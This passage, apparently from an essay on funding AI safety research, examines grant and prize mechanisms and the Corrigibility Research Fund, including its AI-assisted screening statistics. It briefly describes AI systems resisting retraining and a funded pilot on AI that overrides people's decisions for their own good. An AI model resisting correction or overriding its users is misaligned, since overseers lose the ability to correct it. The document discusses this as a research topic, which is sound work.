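Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons for their grants and some of their conflicts of interest, but its list of projects doesn't record how they turned out. Later funders check some of the results. For example, in May 2025 two regrantors gave about $3,000 to Split Personality Training, a project by Florian Dietz. The manager of another fund enjoyed the resulting paper, and in 2026 he gave Dietz $20,000 for new work.

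### Grants for values and society

In 2023 OpenAI awarded ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. The grants paid for decision-making processes, so applicants didn't have to defend any particular rules. Each team had to try its process on at least 500 people and publish a report. A funder can easily check whether a team met these requirements, but meeting them shows only that the process ran. People who dislike the outcome can still deny that it has any authority over them.

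Humanity AI (2026), a $500 million initiative with ten philanthropic founding partners, judges projects by who is in charge of them. In September 2026 it offered $10 million to American non-profits for work in which communities such as teachers, workers or artists set the goals and shape the design. For example, care workers might write rules for how an assistant should advise families about an elderly father. Humanity AI could check afterwards whether the care workers really wrote the rules, but its announcement includes no test of results. Elderly parents might write different rules, and a company whose assistant served both groups would face question B again.

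The Sloan Foundation has granted $580,000 to the philosophers Katie Creel and John Basl for a summer training program, according to *Philosophers Win Grant to Continue Philosophy of AI Summer Graduate Training Program* (Weinberg, 2026). The program brings about ten doctoral students a year to Boston to train in research on AI ethics and the philosophy of science of AI. Sloan can count the students who finish, but it will take years to see what they do with the training, and by then journals and hiring committees will have done most of the judging of their work. The grant therefore suits a subject in which nobody can specify the answers, although its students may never work on question B.

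### More money than people to assess it

Funders may soon have far more to give. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Pollard cites a rough estimate that leading AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. But most of this money may go to causes such as global health. Many Anthropic employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until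 spring 2027.

Even a small share for AI safety could overwhelm the people who assess grants. Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work seriously. In 2025 Coefficient Giving had three people investigating more than $140 million of technical safety grants, or about $47 million each. If funding grows tenfold and each grant needs as much attention as before, funders will need ten times as many assessors. Supporters of pull funding conclude that donors should promise money for results instead, so that nobody has to assess plans or applicants.

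That works when a computer can score the results. Otherwise somebody has to read them, and finished work usually takes longer to read than a proposal. Suppose 100 people want to work on question B. One person could read their proposals in 50 hours, at half an hour each. If all 100 wrote essays and three judges each spent two hours on every essay, the judging would take 600 hours.

Funders can also give more money without more assessors by making larger grants. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to one organization, Resolution, in a single award. However, large grants leave later choices to whoever runs the organization, and a field with a few big laboratories has fewer independent starting points for research.

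A third reply is to pay assessors better and stop them from repeating one another's work. Lightcone Commons is a platform on which several funders consider the same applications. Its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* asks applicants what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and some practical details. Evaluators then recommend a sum. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that if two funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total giving in that round. If one is giving away $3 million and the other $1 million, a $100,000 project costs them $75,000 and $25,000, so neither gains much by waiting for the other to pay.

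Evaluators on the platform receive 2% of the money that funders let them direct. That is $500 for a $25,000 grant and $20,000 for a $1 million grant, although the smaller grant may take as long to assess. The fee therefore gives evaluators a reason to neglect small grants, which Lightcone Commons itself considers among the most effective.

A simpler process saves time too. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for about $10 million of work on what smaller countries can do about AI, says a first application should take under an hour and promises a final decision within eight weeks. But short forms make it easier to apply, so funders have more applications to read. They can use an AI model to help, and one small fund has published detailed figures on how that went.

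### The Corrigibility Research Fund

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. If engineers decide to retrain an assistant to fix a fault, a corrigible assistant doesn't resist, and it might point out other faults they have missed. Some researchers use the term to mean little more than obeying orders or shutting down on request, while Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute means a broader disposition to keep people in control and help them notice mistakes.

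Harms became the unpaid manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund in 2026. Peter McCluskey donated money to start it. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind Lightcone Commons, houses the fund and formally approves each payment. The fund planned to give away at least $200,000 that year, about half in grants and half in retroactive prizes. Harms ruled out awards to himself, his family and his colleagues at the institute.

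More than 100 people applied for grants by the August deadline and asked for about $2.5 million in total. Eight applications won $132,000:

| Project | Grant |
|---|---|
| A test of corrigibility, and training models to be corrigible | $35,000 |
| How models represent corrigibility internally | $20,000 |
| A channel through which a model can flag its own bad behavior | $20,000 |
| A mathematical definition of corrigibility | $20,000 |
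| Support for Principled Agents, a new research group | $20,000 |
| Games that illustrate corrigibility | $12,500 |
| A student's attempt to train a corrigible model | $3,000 |
| A pilot study of AI systems that override people's decisions for their own good | $1,500 |

Harms gave more weight to the applicants than to their plans. He expected people to exaggerate in their applications, and he thought redirecting someone's career towards alignment could matter much more than the first project. But he knew that going by reputation would favor people who were already well known, so he looked for relative outsiders who had shown an interest in corrigibility before there was any money in it.

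Harms also gave feedback on early drafts. Several winners had first sent proposals that he discouraged, then came back with much better ones. This kind of help is an advantage of grants, because a contest usually judges only what arrives by the deadline. Feedback also tells applicants what the judge likes. Harms had published a good deal about corrigibility, and he became suspicious when people cited his work without showing that they had thought about it.

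### A second opinion from an AI model

Harms read every application and rated it as not promising, promising or very promising. He then asked Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to make its own assessment of 93 of them using a written account of his method. When the two disagreed about whether an application was promising at all, he looked at it again.

| Outcome | Share of applications |
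|---|---|
| Both gave the same first rating | 73% |
| Both saw promise, but to different degrees | 6% |
| They disagreed, and Harms came round to the model's view | 13% |
| They disagreed, and the model's rating changed after Harms added to its instructions | 4% |
| They disagreed, and Harms overruled the model | 3% |

The model agreed with Harms on 73% of the applications, but he had rated about 75% of them as not promising, so a judge who rejected everything would have agreed with him slightly more often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.3 on these figures. That is about the same as for the two NeurIPS committees, even though the model was following Harms's own method and could sometimes see his email replies to applicants.

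The model was still useful. The exercise took about 13 hours and led Harms to change his mind in about one case in eight, mostly from promising to not promising. He did not let the model decide anything, and he interviewed some of the finalists himself.

The model's mistakes are a warning to anyone who would use a model to assess work on question B. It often gave applicants credit when their technical claims matched code it could run. Harms wanted to know whether applicants understood the concept and cared about it, which no program could test. He wasn't worried about false technical claims. An assessor that rewards whatever it can verify would favor a dataset over an argument, much as a bonus for measurable tasks favors those tasks over others in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

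### Few philosophers applied

Many applicants wanted to test whether current AI models behave corrigibly. Harms found most such tests easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work, a mathematical definition of corrigibility, or research on whether corrigibility might harm an AI system with interests of its own. Harms considered these among the most promising directions.

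The call may have been partly responsible. It invited pure theory but said the fund was unlikely to support anything too esoteric for people who make decisions about real AI systems. Applicants may also have thought a funder was more likely to pay for an experiment. One winner, a student of mathematics and philosophy, spent the summer writing essays on corrigibility that Harms valued, then applied for money to train a model. Harms paid for the training but hoped it wouldn't distract the student from theory. A funder that wants arguments should probably say so and give an example of a purely philosophical project it would support.

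Corrigibility also raises question B again. Its supporters hope to avoid choosing an AI system's values by having it defer to a person. But if a brother and sister share an assistant and want to correct its advice about their father in opposite directions, somebody has to decide whose correction the assistant follows.

### Prizes for work that already existed

Harms gave $27,000 in prizes in July and another $48,000 at the end of September. The money went to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams, none of whom had to apply (Harms, 2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*). Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a paper on designing goals that let an AI system accept changes to them. Harms called the paper perhaps the clearest recent advance, though he did not think any of the past year's papers was a huge leap.

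He deliberately passed over famous contributors such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, because a modest sum would do more for less established researchers. This avoided a common problem with recognition prizes, which tend to go to people who are already well known. It also meant that the prizes were not awarded solely for the importance of the work.

The fund had promised prizes for research done in 2026, but Harms also considered work from the previous few years. He admitted that the awards were more improvised than he would have liked and reflected "only my single perspective". He hoped to give more than $60,000 in further prizes in December, but had not announced any winners by December 5.

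Hudson's case shows how much a retroactive prize depends on what the judge has read. Harms missed the paper when it came out in 2025. He asks people to send him work he should know about, which helps, but this favors authors whose friends nominate their work.

### One judge and two mechanisms

This fund can't be used to tell whether grants or prizes work better, even though the same person ran both on the same question. The grants mostly went to newcomers with plans, and the prizes to people who had already produced something. Hudson belongs to both groups, because Principled Agents is Hudson's organization. The funded projects may not have results until 2027, and the prizewinners did their work before they knew about the prize money.

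Applicants asked the fund for about 19 times what it awarded, which shows that a part-time volunteer can attract serious interest in a narrow conceptual question. The fund also gives a rare public account of how a grantmaker thinks, including his doubts about his own choices.

It can't show how far the awards depended on Harms. The AI model was not an independent judge, and Harms's views have changed. He once wrote that a corrigible AI agent whose user dies should leave a note and shut itself down. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (Harms, 2026), he argues that the agent should instead stop acting but stay aware, so that people can still correct it if it is mistaken. Somebody he had recently debated held a position close to his old one, and a paper defending that position might have impressed him more a few years ago.

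A second expert with a narrower idea of corrigibility could rate the same 93 applications without seeing Harms's notes. If the two chose mostly different winners, future applicants would know that the outcome depends heavily on the judge. Harms also named nine applicants who came close to winning. In 2028, outside readers could compare those applicants' work with that of the eight projects he funded, without being told which had received funding. With so few projects, only a large difference would be informative.

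### When a retroactive prize changes what people do

A retroactive prize spares researchers from writing applications, but it affects future research only if people expect more prizes. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a probability s that a fund will still be paying in t years, and a probability p of then winning a prize V. At an annual interest rate i, the chance of a prize is worth

s × p × V / (1 + i)ᵗ

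to them today. For a $14,000 prize in two years, with s = 0.5, p = 0.2 and interest at 5%, that is about $1,270. Few people could spend months on a paper for that. Harms hopes that his prizes will become regular, predictable and large, which would raise s, p and V.

He also hopes that researchers will start a project with a grant and earn a prize later if it goes well. Together, the two payments would resemble Manso's contract for exploration, which tolerates early failure and rewards later success. Unlike in Manso's model, where success is a plain fact, a judge would have to decide whether the project had succeeded.

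A donor who wants to raise s has to show that the money will still be there. Delaney recommends using a reputable organization with very little risk of bankruptcy. The money is also at risk when donors hold their wealth in AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would reduce the Anthropic founders' $112 billion to about $22 billion. According to another comment, money for AI safety might matter less in that case, but a researcher who had worked for years toward a prize would still want to be paid. A donor could avoid the problem by setting the prize money aside at the start and holding it in safer assets.

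Delaney thinks prizes could also help researchers who might hurt their reputations by taking grants from people who work at AI companies. A prize with clear criteria and independent judges would reduce that problem, though not remove it.

### Judging the same work ten times

A comment on Delaney's post proposed a $1 billion retroactive prize covering ten years of work. Ten successive juries would judge each year's work, one jury a year, starting the year after the work was done. Work from year 1 would be judged in years 2 to 11, and work from year 10 in years 11 to 20. Each of the 100 juries would award $10 million.

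Early verdicts would give researchers some money soon, and later ones would reward work that lasts. Someone who won every time would collect $100 million, which at 5% interest is worth about $77 million in the year the work was done. The commenter suggests choosing jurors who are famous or have published their views, so that researchers can predict what they will value. This would also make it easier to tailor work to the jurors' tastes, though less so for verdicts ten years away, because nobody knows what those jurors will think by then.

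A foundation could try this on question B for $1 million, at $10,000 a verdict. Later juries would know more than the first, because by then companies might have tried a proposal and found that it gave advice both the brother and the sister considered cruel, or a critic might have found a contradiction in it. The same approach could help with corrigibility, since researchers might have trained a system on one definition before the later juries met and seen what it did.

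No such discovery would show a jury whether the majority ought to decide. If the first three juries rewarded an essay defending majority rule and the next seven rewarded its main rival, the arguments might have improved, or the foundation might just have picked different people. The foundation could find out by inviting a few jurors to serve again every few years and asking them to explain any change of mind. A juror who switched sides because of a new objection could name it, and readers could judge it for themselves.
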